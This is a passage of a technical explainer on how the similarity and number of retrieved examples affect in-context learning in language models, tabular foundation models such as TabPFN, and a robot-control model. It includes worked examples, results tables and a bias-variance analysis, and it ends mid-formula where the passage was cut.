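# How the nearness and number of examples in a prompt affect in-context learning

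## In-context learning, attention and retrieved examples

In-context learning is when a trained AI model performs a new task by using examples of it in the prompt, the model's input. The model predicts an answer for a new case from those examples without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Large language models do this with text, and a newer family of models does it with table rows. Both are transformers, a type of neural network that a team mostly from Google introduced in 2017.

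In-context learning depends heavily on the examples in the prompt. Examples that resemble the new case often help more than those that don't, and a larger set often helps more than a small one. But a prompt has limited room, and a collection of solved cases can contain thousands or millions, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

### A prompt with three examples

Suppose a company wants to sort customer messages by department. It could write this prompt:

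> Message: You charged me twice this month. Department: billing
>
> Message: My parcel has not arrived. Department: delivery
>
> Message: The app closes as soon as I open it. Department: technical
>
> Message: There is a payment on my card that I don't recognise. Department:

Each of the first three lines is an example, an input paired with its answer (papers also call it a demonstration or a shot). The last line is the query, the new input whose answer the model must predict. The model continues the text, and the most probable continuation should be "billing". The prompt doesn't define the departments, so the model has to rely on the three examples and what it learned in training.

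With k examples, the model's prediction is a conditional probability, which Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, and many others since write in more or less this form:

$$p(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

Here x is the query, y is a possible answer to it, and each pair $x_i, y_i$ is an example. In the prompt above, k is 3. Choosing examples means choosing the pairs between the bar and the final x.

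In ordinary training, an optimiser shows the model a dataset, typically thousands of examples or more, and slightly adjusts the weights after each batch. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. As the prompt goes through the network's layers (a forward pass), each layer computes activations, temporary numbers that depend on the prompt. Replacing one example with another changes the activations, which changes the probabilities of the answers. Once the prompt is removed, the model keeps nothing from the examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the practice in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3.

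They also left open whether in-context learning is really learning, since the model might only be recognising a task it had already met in training. Early experiments, reviewed in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, supported both views. When Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, the models did about as well as before on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. When Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels, large models followed them often enough that their accuracy fell below 50%, while small models kept to the usual meaning of the words. Both experiments predate 2024.

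This disagreement affects how to choose examples. If the examples only identify the task, a few in the right format are enough, and it hardly matters which. But if the model works out from them how inputs map to answers, both the choice and the number should matter a good deal.

### Tokens, embeddings and the context window

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the original transformer paper, used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers it can do arithmetic on (512 numbers in that first transformer). Training sets these numbers, and items with similar roles tend to end up with similar lists. An embedding can also represent something larger than a token, such as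 a whole message or a row of a table.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. Context length is the amount of material actually in the prompt. It differs from the number of examples, since ten legal contracts can take up more room than a thousand customer messages. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, and Brown and colleagues could typically fit 10 to 100 examples in it. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had a window of 1,050,000 tokens, 922,000 of them available for input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* had a window of a million. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages in *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

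If a customer message and its label take 25 tokens, GPT-3 had room for about 80 labeled messages and GPT-6 Astra has room for about 37,000. But a large company may have millions on file.

### How softmax attention works

Most of a transformer's operations process each position in the prompt separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so any effect the examples have on the answer must come through it.

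In the version that Vaswani and colleagues described, each attention layer computes three vectors from every item's current embedding: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (An item's query vector is different from the query at the end of the prompt.) To update the item where the answer is due, the layer multiplies that item's query vector, entry by entry, with the key vector of each item in the context and adds up the products. This gives each item in the context a score, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. The layer then divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in a key vector, because vectors with many entries otherwise produce scores so large that training stalls.

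The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, and divides each result by the sum of them all:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Say the three examples in the customer prompt get scores of 2, 1 and 0. (This treats each example as a single item. In a real language model a message spans several tokens, and each token gets its own weight.)

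| Example | Score | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged twice (billing) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Missing parcel (delivery) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| App closes (technical) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 |

Finally, the layer multiplies each item's value vector by its weight and adds the results. If the value vectors encoded only the labels, the output would be 67% billing, 24% delivery and 9% technical.

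Softmax never gives an item a weight of exactly zero, so even an irrelevant example contributes a little. The ratio between two weights depends only on the gap between their scores, whatever else is in the context. A gap of one point means a factor of 2.72, and a gap of five points means a factor of about 148. Because the weights must sum to one, adding an item reduces the weights of the items already there, an effect known as attention dilution. This competition comes from the choice of softmax. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) describes experiments with sigmoid weights, which the network computes independently for each item, on the reasoning that items should not compete in some applications.

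A transformer combines many such calculations to make a prediction. The first transformer ran eight in parallel, called heads, in each attention layer and stacked six layers in each of its two halves. From the second layer on, the vectors being compared already contain a mixture of other items, so a high weight in one head is weak evidence about the final answer.

### Tables, where each row is an example

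The company might instead keep its cases in a spreadsheet, with columns for the customer's account age, the order value and the hour of the message, and a last column for the department. A prior-data fitted network is a transformer that takes such data, with the labelled rows as examples and an unlabelled row as the query.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues introduced the idea in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). Their method starts with a prior, which in practice is a program that generates artificial datasets. Each training step draws a dataset from the prior, hides some of the labels, has the network predict them from the remaining rows, and adjusts the weights to make the hidden labels more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network makes predictions for a new, real table in a single forward pass.

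Müller and colleagues proved that this exercise has a definite target. A network that does it as well as possible outputs the posterior predictive distribution,

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D)\, dt$$

where D is the set of labelled rows and t is a task, meaning one possible rule connecting inputs to labels. Every rule in the prior makes its own prediction for x, and the formula averages these predictions, counting each rule in proportion to its probability given the rows. A trained network only approximates this average, and the average is only as good as the prior.

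TabPFN is the best-known network of this type. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained the version in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* on about 100 million artificial datasets. They point out that a word keeps its meaning across documents, whereas the same value can mean quite different things in two tables. This makes tables a cleaner case than text for the dispute over learning, because the network can use general patterns from its prior but has to get the link between a particular table's columns and labels from the rows it is given.

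Müller and colleagues gave their transformer for tables no information about the position of each row, so shuffling the rows does not affect its predictions. With language models, order can matter a great deal. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, a survey by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), cites earlier work in which reordering the same examples took accuracy on some tasks from near chance to the best then known. A test on text therefore has to separate the effect of which examples are present from the effect of their order.

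According to *TabPFN-3* (2026) by Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, the first version got state-of-the-art results on tables of up to 1,000 rows, the second on up to 10,000, and TabPFN-3, in May 2026, on up to a million rows with at most 200 columns. TabPFN-3.5 followed in September, according to Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026). For classification, TabPFN-3 finishes with almost exactly the calculation in the table above. It scores the embedding of the query row against the embedding of every labelled row, applies softmax, and averages the labels with the resulting weights. Prior Labs calls this soft nearest-neighbour retrieval. The embeddings have already passed through the whole network, so two rows can be near each other in this sense and look quite different in the spreadsheet.

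### Choosing examples from a larger pool

The simplest policy is to use a full context, a prompt that holds every available example with no selection for the query. Adding examples can make predictions more accurate and more consistent. In *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026), TabPFN-3 received the raw pixels of handwritten digits as if they were columns of a table. It identified 22.5% of new digits correctly with one example per digit, and 98.6% with 2,000 per digit. The spread in accuracy between random draws of examples shrank from about 4 percentage points to 0.1. Most of the improvement came with the first hundred or so examples, which fits Luo and colleagues' finding that more examples generally help language models, but by less and less each time.

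Those later examples also require more computation. Attention compares items with one another, so the number of attention scores grows with the square of the context length, as *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes for table models. Doubling the number of rows therefore roughly quadruples the attention computation.

Instead of using the same examples for every query, a program can retrieve a new set for each one from a larger pool, usually by similarity. Liu and colleagues described the standard procedure, nearest-neighbour selection. A separate encoder network computes an embedding of each input in the pool, which it can do in advance, and of the query when it arrives. The program then puts the k inputs whose embeddings are closest to the query's into the prompt, along with their answers. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers and the query were at (3,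 1), pool inputs at (3, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 5) would be at distances 1, 2 and 5, so with k = 2 the program would use the first two. The program compares only inputs because the query's answer is still unknown.

In 2021, researchers often had to select examples because the model's context window could not hold them all. For the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Liu and colleagues had a pool of 78,800 solved questions. They wanted to use 64 per prompt, but 64 would not fit in GPT-3's context window, so they used 10.

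Retrieval and attention both favour some examples over others, but at different stages and by different measures. The retriever selects examples before the model runs, using distances computed by its own encoder, and any example it leaves out has a weight of exactly zero. Softmax attention then weights the remaining examples, and can make a weight small but never zero. The model therefore cannot recover a relevant example that the retriever missed, though it could still use that example if all the candidates were in its context.

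A retrieved example is useful to the extent that it improves the prediction for the query, and similarity to the query is an imperfect proxy for this. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, observed that picking each example separately for its closeness to the query can fill a prompt with near-duplicates, which take up room and add no information.

A full context takes a lot of computation to process, but it is the same for every query, so a model can process it once and reuse the result. Hollmann and colleagues did this with a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns and cut prediction time on an ordinary processor from 32 seconds to 0.1 seconds. Retrieved contexts are short, but each query has its own, so the model must process each one from scratch.

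Choosing examples from a pool involves a trade-off between using more examples and using nearer ones. Larger context windows ease this trade-off but don't remove it, even when the entire pool fits. If examples are added in order of distance from the query, each is at least as far away as those before it, so a longer list is more distant on average. The thousandth neighbour may have little to do with the query.

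## How nearness is measured and when it predicts usefulness

Whether the thousandth neighbour, or even the first, is related to the query depends on how the retriever measures distance. Some retrievers compare words and others compare embeddings, but neither comparison directly measures how useful an example is.

### Wording, meaning and usefulness

The classic measure of similar wording is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It scores two texts by the words they share, and rare words count for more than common ones. Each occurrence of a word has the weight

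$$\log \frac{N}{n}$$

where N is the number of texts in the pool and n is the number that contain the word. In a pool of 1,000 customer messages, "payment" might appear in 50 and "my" in 800. An occurrence of "payment" then weighs about 3.0 and an occurrence of "my" about 0.2. BM25, the version that most experiments on retrieval use, extends TF-IDF by giving less and less credit for repetitions and correcting for the length of the text.

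Matching words fails when people describe the same thing in different words. The earlier query, "There is a payment on my card that I don't recognise", has no word in common with "You charged me twice this month", the one billing example in that prompt. It shares "my" with the message about the missing parcel and "I" with the one about the app, so TF-IDF would rank both above the example that helps.

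Embedding distance avoids this problem if the encoder has learned that charges and payments are related. Some retrievers use straight-line distance, and others use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. The points (3, 1) and (6, 2) lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, even though they are 3.2 apart. Table models such as TabPFN-3 measure nearness in their own learned space.

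Neither word overlap nor embedding similarity is always the better way to choose examples. *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (Rubin, Herzig and Berant, 2021) found that BM25, which matches words, chose better examples than sentence embeddings on all three of its datasets. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that embeddings did better in 35 of 36 comparisons across six datasets and six models. Both papers used sentence encoders from the same family, so the tasks probably explain the difference. Rubin and colleagues' tasks required translating requests into formal commands or steps, where particular words from the request often reappear in the answer.

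Usefulness is a property of the prediction. For an example e, a query x and its right answer y, one way to write it is

$$u(e) = p(y \mid e, x) - p(y \mid x)$$

which is the probability of the right answer with the example in the prompt, minus the probability without it. Parry, Ganguly and Chandra (2024), in *In-Context Learning*, proposed a yes-or-no version for search engineers, in which an example is relevant if including it leads to a correct prediction. Both versions require the right answer, so for a new query a retriever has to use similarity as a stand-in.

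The usefulness of the nearest examples also depends on the model, and they can lower accuracy. In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (2026) had Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy fell from 89.7% with no examples to 58.8% with the four nearest ones. When the same model sorted questions by type, the four nearest examples raised its accuracy from 40.0% to 72.6%.

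### Two problems with the same story

Arithmetic word problems make it easy to separate similarity from usefulness. Take this query:

> Mia has 4 boxes of pencils, with 6 pencils in each box. How many pencils does she have?

Suppose the pool contains these two solved problems:

> Mia has 4 boxes of pencils and buys 6 more boxes. How many boxes does she have? 4 + 6 = 10
>
> A theatre has 9 rows, with 12 seats in each row. How many seats does it have? 9 × 12 = 108

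The first example has almost the same words as the query, including the same numbers. It is probably also closer in embedding space, since both are about Mia and her pencils. But it demonstrates addition, and the query requires multiplication. The theatre problem demonstrates multiplication but has nothing else in common with the query.

One remedy is to change what the retriever compares. *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable* (Schoch and Ji, 2025), a survey of how data affects in-context learning, describes a method in which a language model first rewrites each problem as a description of the skills it requires. The retriever then measures the distance between these descriptions, which leave out details such as the pencils and the theatre.

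*Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (Ye, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) tested models of the GPT-3 generation on school problems that required both addition and multiplication. The strongest model solved 50.3% of them when its examples used only addition, 50.1% when they used only multiplication, and 52.0% with an equal mix of the two. The difference was small, presumably because the model already knew both operations. Current models can solve such problems without any examples, so mismatches should matter most where the prompt is the only source of the rule, as with a company's own list of departments.

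### The closest examples against the farthest

In 2021, Liu and colleagues ran an early test of whether nearness matters. They drew 100 random questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. GPT-3 answered each question twice, once with the 10 closest solved questions in the pool, measured by embedding distance, as examples and once with the 10 farthest. Its answers exactly matched the reference answers, ignoring articles and punctuation, 46.0% of the time with the closest examples and 31.0% with the farthest.

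The test compared the closest examples with the farthest, but not with randomly chosen ones, which are the realistic alternative to retrieval. The 15-point gap could therefore appear even if the closest examples were no better than random ones and the farthest lowered the score. The test also used only a hundred questions, so each score has a standard error of about 5 points.

Liu and colleagues' larger experiments compared the nearest examples with random ones. With the same encoder, the nearest examples raised GPT-3's score on the full Natural Questions test from 28.6 to 40.0, and on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, from 41.0 to 47.7. On TriviaQA, however, they lowered it from 59.2 to 57.5. The team then kept the pool and language model the same but measured distance with a version of the encoder trained further on pairs of sentences with related meanings. With the nearest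 examples by this measure, GPT-3 scored 62.4 on TriviaQA.

But that extra training reduced accuracy on film reviews from 92.0% to 90.2%, whereas an encoder with extra training on sentiment reached 93.4%. Random examples averaged 88.0%, give or take 2.7 points between draws. An encoder seems to measure nearness best on tasks similar to those it was trained on.

Liu and colleagues also classified the film reviews without GPT-3, by taking a majority vote among the nearest examples' labels. With the original encoder, this was right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance. Yet GPT-3 reached the 92.0% above with examples chosen by the same encoder, so they were not useful to it because their labels matched the right answer.

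### Retrievers trained on the right answer

If similarity is only a stand-in for usefulness, a retriever could learn to predict usefulness directly. Rubin and colleagues trained such a retriever on cases with known answers, using a language model to score the candidate examples.

For each solved case, BM25 first finds 50 others with similar answers. The language model then reads each candidate together with the input x and computes

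$$s(e) = p(y \mid e, x)$$

This is the first term of the usefulness formula. The second is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking. The five highest-scoring candidates count as good examples for that case, and the five lowest-scoring count as bad ones. Since BM25 scored all 50 highly, the bad ones are hard to tell from the good ones by wording.

Next, two encoders learn to reproduce these grades, one for queries and one for examples. Their similarity score, sim, combines the two embeddings in the same way as an attention score. Training minimises

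$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\, e^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\, e^+)} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\, e_j^-)}}$$

where $e^+$ is a good example and the $e_j^-$ are the others in the comparison. The fraction is a softmax weight, so training pushes the weight on the good example towards one. After that, the retriever selects by nearness like any other, but in a space that training has arranged by usefulness.

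With examples chosen by the trained retriever, GPT-Neo got 31.9%, 64.2% and 54.3% of outputs right on the three datasets, against 26.0%, 52.9% and 46.1% with BM25 and less than 9% on each with random examples. This setting favours any retriever, because GPT-Neo had to produce an unusual notation that it could hardly guess without a relevant example. Rubin and colleagues also had GPT-Neo rank the candidate examples using the correct output, which raised the scores to 43.1%, 71.6% and 73.7%. The pool therefore contained more useful examples than those the retriever chose.

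One of their cases resembles the pencil problem. The query was "Give the code of the airport with the least flights." A rival retriever, which learned from overlap between answers, ranked a question about the destination with the fewest flights first. The trained retriever chose a question about the code of the city with the most students. That question had a different subject from the query but required nearly the same steps (count something for each place, find the highest or lowest count, and return a code). GPT-Neo got the query right only with the trained retriever's examples.

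A retriever trained on GPT-Neo's grades also beat BM25 by 5 to 11 points when used with GPT-3, which is over 60 times larger.

Song and colleagues replaced the grading with the judgement of a Jev model, a type of model new in 2026 that outputs probabilities for a set of options instead of writing text. They retrieved the 20 nearest examples, asked the model whether each would be useful for the query, and kept the four with the highest probability of a yes. Averaged over five classification tasks, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 73.4% to as much as 80.0%.

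To save computation, they also trained a small network to imitate the judge and tested it on two larger models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 84.0% to 85.8% and Qwen3.8-Flash from 85.6% to 86.6%. A network imitating a second judge improved them by 1.0 and 0.6 points. With 500 questions per task, each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The judge also has no access to the model that will answer. On the film reviews where the nearest examples lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy, the judge's choices lowered it further, to about 54%.

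### Why ten near-duplicates add little

Rubin and colleagues scored each candidate as if it would be the only example in the prompt, and they left interactions between examples to future work. Suppose the company's pool contains a hundred complaints about double charges. The 10 examples nearest to the query about an unrecognised payment may all be double charges labelled "billing". The model can learn where double charges go from the first, and the other nine repeat the same information. If the company sends suspected fraud to a separate department, the model can't learn that from any of the 10. Scoring them one at a time would not expose the problem, since each is a reasonable choice on its own.

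A simple fix, from document search, is maximal marginal relevance. Xi Ye, Iyer and colleagues used it to build a set one example at a time. Each step adds the candidate e with the highest value of

$$\lambda\, S(x, e) - (1 - \lambda) \max_{e' \in T} S(e, e')$$

where S is similarity, T is the set so far, and λ sets how much closeness to the query counts against repetition. Say a first example is already in the set and λ is 0.5. A second candidate has similarity 0.88 to the query but 0.95 to the first example, so it scores −0.035. A third has similarity 0.70 to the query and 0.30 to the first example. It scores 0.20 and gets the place.

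On school maths problems, with OpenAI's Codex as the model, diversity helped only among examples that were already relevant. Accuracy was 66.7% when λ, the weight on closeness to the query, was 1, which is ordinary nearest-neighbour selection. It rose to 68.2% with λ at 0.5 or 0.6, and fell to 63.5% with λ at 0, which ignores closeness.

Jiacheng Ye and colleagues, in their 2023 work on compositional exemplars, score whole sets with a determinantal point process. This is a probability distribution over sets that favours unlike items. It arranges the similarities between the examples in a matrix, and the probability of a set grows with the matrix's determinant. For two examples with similarity s (and similarity 1 to themselves), the determinant is 1 − s². At s = 0.95 that is about 0.10, and at s = 0.30 it is 0.91, so the dissimilar pair scores nine times higher. The full method adds a term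 for relevance to the query:

$$\log \mathrm{score}(T) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{i \in T} r_i + \log \det(L_T)$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance of example i and $L_T$ is the similarity matrix. A larger λ now means more weight on diversity. To train the encoders that produce these numbers, the team sampled 50 sets of 16 examples for each solved case and had a language model compute the probability of the right answer given each whole set. This applies Rubin and colleagues' grading to sets, so a set of near-duplicates gets a low grade if it helps little.

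Diversity is itself only a proxy for usefulness, because a varied set of examples can still miss what the query needs. Kweon and colleagues' method, TopicK, selects examples for coverage instead. It trains a small network to estimate which topics a text involves. A candidate scores higher if it covers topics that the query requires, especially those on which the model has low accuracy without examples. After each selection, TopicK counts only topics that the chosen examples do not yet cover.

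In one test of TopicK, the query was what to call organisms that eat mainly plants (the right answer was "herbivore"). All the methods started with the same example, about carnivores. A method that picks the examples that most reduce the model's uncertainty then added another about carnivores, while TopicK added one about herbivores and then one about omnivores. With TopicK, the perplexity of the right answer (roughly, the inverse of the probability per token, so 1 means certainty) fell from 2.87 with no examples to 2.15 with one, 1.63 with two and 1.37 with three.

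The table gives Kweon and colleagues' results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in percent correct with eight examples.

| Task | No examples | Random | Wording (BM25) | Nearest embeddings | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 64.7 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 68.6 |
| School science | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 95.2 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 53.7 | 72.8 | 75.7 | 78.0 | 81.4 |
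| Does one sentence imply another? | 44.1 | 46.4 | 50.8 | 66.3 | 68.1 |
| Medical exams | 58.3 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Law | 87.4 | 93.6 | 94.7 | 96.3 | 97.6 |

Examples with the nearest embeddings beat random examples on every task, a comparison the closest-against-farthest test did not include. Choosing examples for coverage added about 1 to 3 more points. On four of the six tasks, that gain was smaller than the gain from replacing random examples with the nearest ones. For a smaller Llama model, switching off the rule about new topics cut coverage's advantage over nearest neighbours on the medical exams from 2.0 points to 0.3, so most of that advantage came from avoiding repetition.

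No fixed mix of similarity and diversity is best. Schoch and Ji cite work that compared choosing examples by similarity, by diversity, and by half of each, and none was best on every dataset. Parry and colleagues suggest also varying the number of examples, with a few when a query's nearest neighbours look useful and more when they look poor. Very close neighbours also carry a risk, since a model may copy their answers.

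### A robot that did no better with similar examples

*Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) separates similarity from usefulness most clearly. It studies a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, such as to put a wine bottle on a rack. The model's examples are recordings of the arm doing the task, with 20 for each task. At every step, the model retrieves the four recorded frames that look most like the current camera image and uses them as context. Li and colleagues kept this retrieval method the same and varied which five of the 20 recordings the model could retrieve from.

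They defined a recording's usefulness by its effect on success. For each task, they drew 60 random sets of five recordings and ran the robot 10 times with each set. They then fitted a regression that predicts a set's success rate from the recordings in it. A recording's coefficient is its usefulness relative to the other 19. The tests used starting positions that were not used in the fitting, so overfitting could not inflate the results.

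Over 19 tasks and 760 runs per method, the robot succeeded 66.4% of the time with the five most useful recordings, 55.7% with the five most visually similar to the starting scene, 55.5% with five chosen at random, and 43.8% with the five least useful. Choosing by similarity therefore had no measurable benefit over choosing at random, although the data are consistent with an effect of about 4 points in either direction. On one task, the most similar recording ranked 19th out of 20 for usefulness.

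Similarity could still tell tasks apart when their scenes looked different. When Li and colleagues mixed the recordings of two such tasks, the five nearest to the starting scene always came from the right task. When the two tasks shared a scene and differed only in the goal, about half did, as in a random draw. This matters because the model's success on the tasks it had trained on fell from 87.9% to 1.7% when it was given recordings from a wrong task.

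The difference between the pools may explain why nearness helps so much in the text experiments but not in the robot study. The pool for Natural Questions has 79,000 questions on every subject, and most are irrelevant to any given query, so a rough filter helps. In the robot study, every recording in the pool already showed the right task. The remaining visual differences had little to do with which recordings worked, and the correlation between a set's similarity and its success averaged only 0.10.

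Measuring usefulness takes many runs, and the estimates for single recordings were noisy. When Li and colleagues split the runs in half and scored the recordings separately on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.14. The scores were informative mainly in groups of five. A cruder method, which tried 10 random sets for 10 runs each and kept the best, got about two-thirds of the gain with a sixth of the runs.

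The choice of recordings also mattered only within a narrow range of tasks. Li and colleagues required a success rate between 25% and 85% with all 20 recordings, because selection can change little when a robot always fails or nearly always succeeds. Of 73 further tasks they screened, 57 were too hard and 4 too easy, which left 12, or 16%. All the results come from one version of one model, and three other versions they tried made no measurable use of their examples. The advantage of choosing by usefulness rather than similarity also shrank as recordings were added. On the seven tasks where they varied the number, it was 12.9 points with three recordings and 11.8 with five, but only 0.7 with ten, when any two selections from a pool of 20 are likely to overlap.

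## Why using only nearby examples reduces bias and raises variance

Keeping only the nearest examples leaves fewer of them, and a prediction from few examples depends heavily on the chance errors in each one. Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance, and they worked it out for simple averages long before transformers existed.

Imagine drawing many sets of examples from the same source and predicting the answer to the same query from each set. Bias is the difference between the average of those predictions and the truth. Variance measures how far the predictions spread around their own average. Suppose the truth is 10 and three sets lead to predictions of 11, 12 and 13. The average is 12, so the bias is 2. The variance is the mean squared distance from 12, which is 0.67. The mean squared distance from the truth is 4.67, exactly the squared bias plus the variance.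 The same sum holds in general:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x) - f(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x) - \mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)])^2\big]$$

Here f(x) is the true answer for the query x, $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of the set of examples.

### One query on a curve

Suppose the true rule is y = x² and the query is x = 0, so the right answer is 0. The pool has 200 examples spaced evenly from −1 to 1. Each label is the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The predictor averages the labels of all examples within distance h of the query.

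The bias comes from the curve. The true values on both sides of the query are above 0, and the average of x² between −h and h is h²/3, so the prediction is too high by h²/3 on average. The variance comes from the noise. About 200h examples lie within h of the query, and averaging m independent labels divides the noise variance, 0.25, by m. The expected squared error is therefore about

$$\frac{h^4}{9} + \frac{0.25}{200h} = \frac{h^4}{9} + \frac{0.00125}{h}$$

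| Examples averaged | h | Squared bias | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.15 | under 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 62 | 0.31 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 120 | 0.60 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.111 | 0.001 | 0.112 |

The error is smallest at an h of about 0.31, which includes about 62 examples. With only 10 examples, the bias is negligible, but noise makes the error five times larger than the minimum. With all 200, the noise almost cancels out, but the average label is about 0.33 instead of 0, and the error is 22 times larger than the minimum. Any number of examples from 40 to 80 keeps the error within about 30% of the minimum.

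The best number of examples depends on the task. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the best number would be 25, because even a few labels would be reliable. On the flatter curve y = x²/10, it would be about 155, because distant examples would add less bias. The number of neighbours given to a table model as context plays the same role, as *Retrieval & Fine-Tuning for In-Context Tabular Models* (2024) points out.

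The best h also depends on the size of the pool. With 20,000 examples, it falls to 0.12, which includes about 2,460 of them. The best number of neighbours has grown 40-fold, but their share of the pool has fallen from 31% to 12%. The smallest possible error drops from 0.005 to 0.00013. Keeping h at 0.31 would reduce the error only to 0.0011, because adding examples inside a fixed window reduces the variance but not the bias. Averaging all 20,000 labels would still give an error of 0.111.

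### Why a predictor without bias must be local

The window average uses only nearby examples by design. A transformer receives every example in its context, so it is less obvious whether it must also rely on nearby ones. Nagler (2023) studied this question for networks like TabPFN in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*.

The first TabPFN was trained on artificial tables with at most 1,023 rows, yet its predictions kept improving on larger tables. The Bayesian theory behind these networks doesn't explain this improvement, because a network learns to approximate the posterior predictive distribution only at the table sizes it was trained on. Nagler therefore treated the trained network like the window average, as a fixed formula that turns any set of examples into a prediction. The network's weights are the formula's settings, just as h is the window average's setting.

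The argument starts with variance. It assumes that a single example loses influence as the context grows. Let D and D′ be two sets of n examples that differ in just one. For large n, the assumption is that

$$|q(y \mid x, D) - q(y \mid x, D')| \le L\, n^{-\alpha}$$

where q is the predicted probability of answer y, and L and α are positive constants. A standard result on functions of many independent variables, McDiarmid's inequality, then leads to Theorem 5.2. With high probability, the prediction lies within a constant times

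$$n^{1/2 - \alpha}$$

of its average over all possible draws of the examples. If α is greater than 1/2, this distance shrinks to zero as n grows, so the variance vanishes.

For instance, a predictor might output the share of "yes" among n yes-or-no labels. Changing one label moves the share by 1/n, so L and α are both 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, the chance that the share is more than 0.05 from its expected value is at most 1.3% with 1,000 examples and 0.01% with 2,000. Nagler proved that a transformer with one attention layer also has an α of 1, whatever its weights.

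Low variance alone doesn't make a prediction right. In the table above, the average of all 200 labels has the lowest variance and the highest error. Theorem 5.4 covers predictors whose bias vanishes as well, and it needs two premises. Single examples must lose influence fast enough for the variance to vanish. And the bias at the query must go to zero for every distribution in some class, where a distribution is one possible way for inputs and answers to arise. The conclusion follows in a few steps:

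1. Take two distributions from the class that have the same rule within some radius of the query and different rules beyond it.
2. Both have the same right answer at the query.
3. Since the bias vanishes for both, the average prediction approaches that same answer under each.
4. Since the variance vanishes too, the prediction from any one set of examples approaches its average.
5. The predictions from the two sets therefore approach each other, even though the labels far from the query follow different rules.
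6. The radius in step 1 can be as small as one likes, so it can shrink towards zero as the number of examples grows.

In the limit, then, replacing the labels of all but the closest examples with labels from another distribution in the class would not change the prediction. A predictor without bias must be local in this sense.

Using distant examples can bias a prediction. Suppose one rule is x² everywhere, and a second is x² within 0.1 of the query but −x² everywhere else. Both rules give 0 at the query, but the average of all labels tends to 0.33 under the first rule and −0.33 under the second. To be right under both rules, a predictor must give the same answer whichever rule produced the distant labels.

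### When the locality theorem has little force

A local predictor is not necessarily a good one. Nagler's example is a predictor that outputs the same probability whatever the examples are. It is local because changing distant labels has no effect on it, but it learns nothing from the examples. Copying the label of the single nearest example is also local, and on the curve it has almost no bias. But its squared error stays near 0.25 however large the pool is, because the noise in a single label is not averaged out.

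The theorem also applies only in the limit of infinitely many examples, and it gives no radius for a context of 200 or 2,000. In the worked case with 200 examples, the best window covered 31% of the range, and some of the examples in it were not close to the query in any everyday sense.

The class of distributions matters even more. Suppose the true rule is a parabola and the predictor is restricted to parabolas. It can then fit one parabola to all 200 examples with no bias, and its squared error at the query is 0.0028, little more than half the error of the best window. The labels near −1 and 1 help because they constrain the parabola's value at 0. The theorem does not rule this out, since a class that contains only parabolas has no two rules that agree near the query and differ elsewhere. Nagler notes that the result means little for a small class and nothing for a class with one member.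 Pretraining gives a model assumptions about which rules are likely, and the narrower those assumptions are, the weaker the case for ignoring distant examples.

A further difficulty is that the two premises pull against each other. A predictor whose bias vanishes over a rich class can rely on only a shrinking share of the examples, which gives each of those more influence. Nagler concludes that α is then unlikely to be 1. For an average of k neighbours, one example can move the prediction by up to 1/k. With d features, the usual choice of k grows as

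$$n^{4/(d+4)}$$

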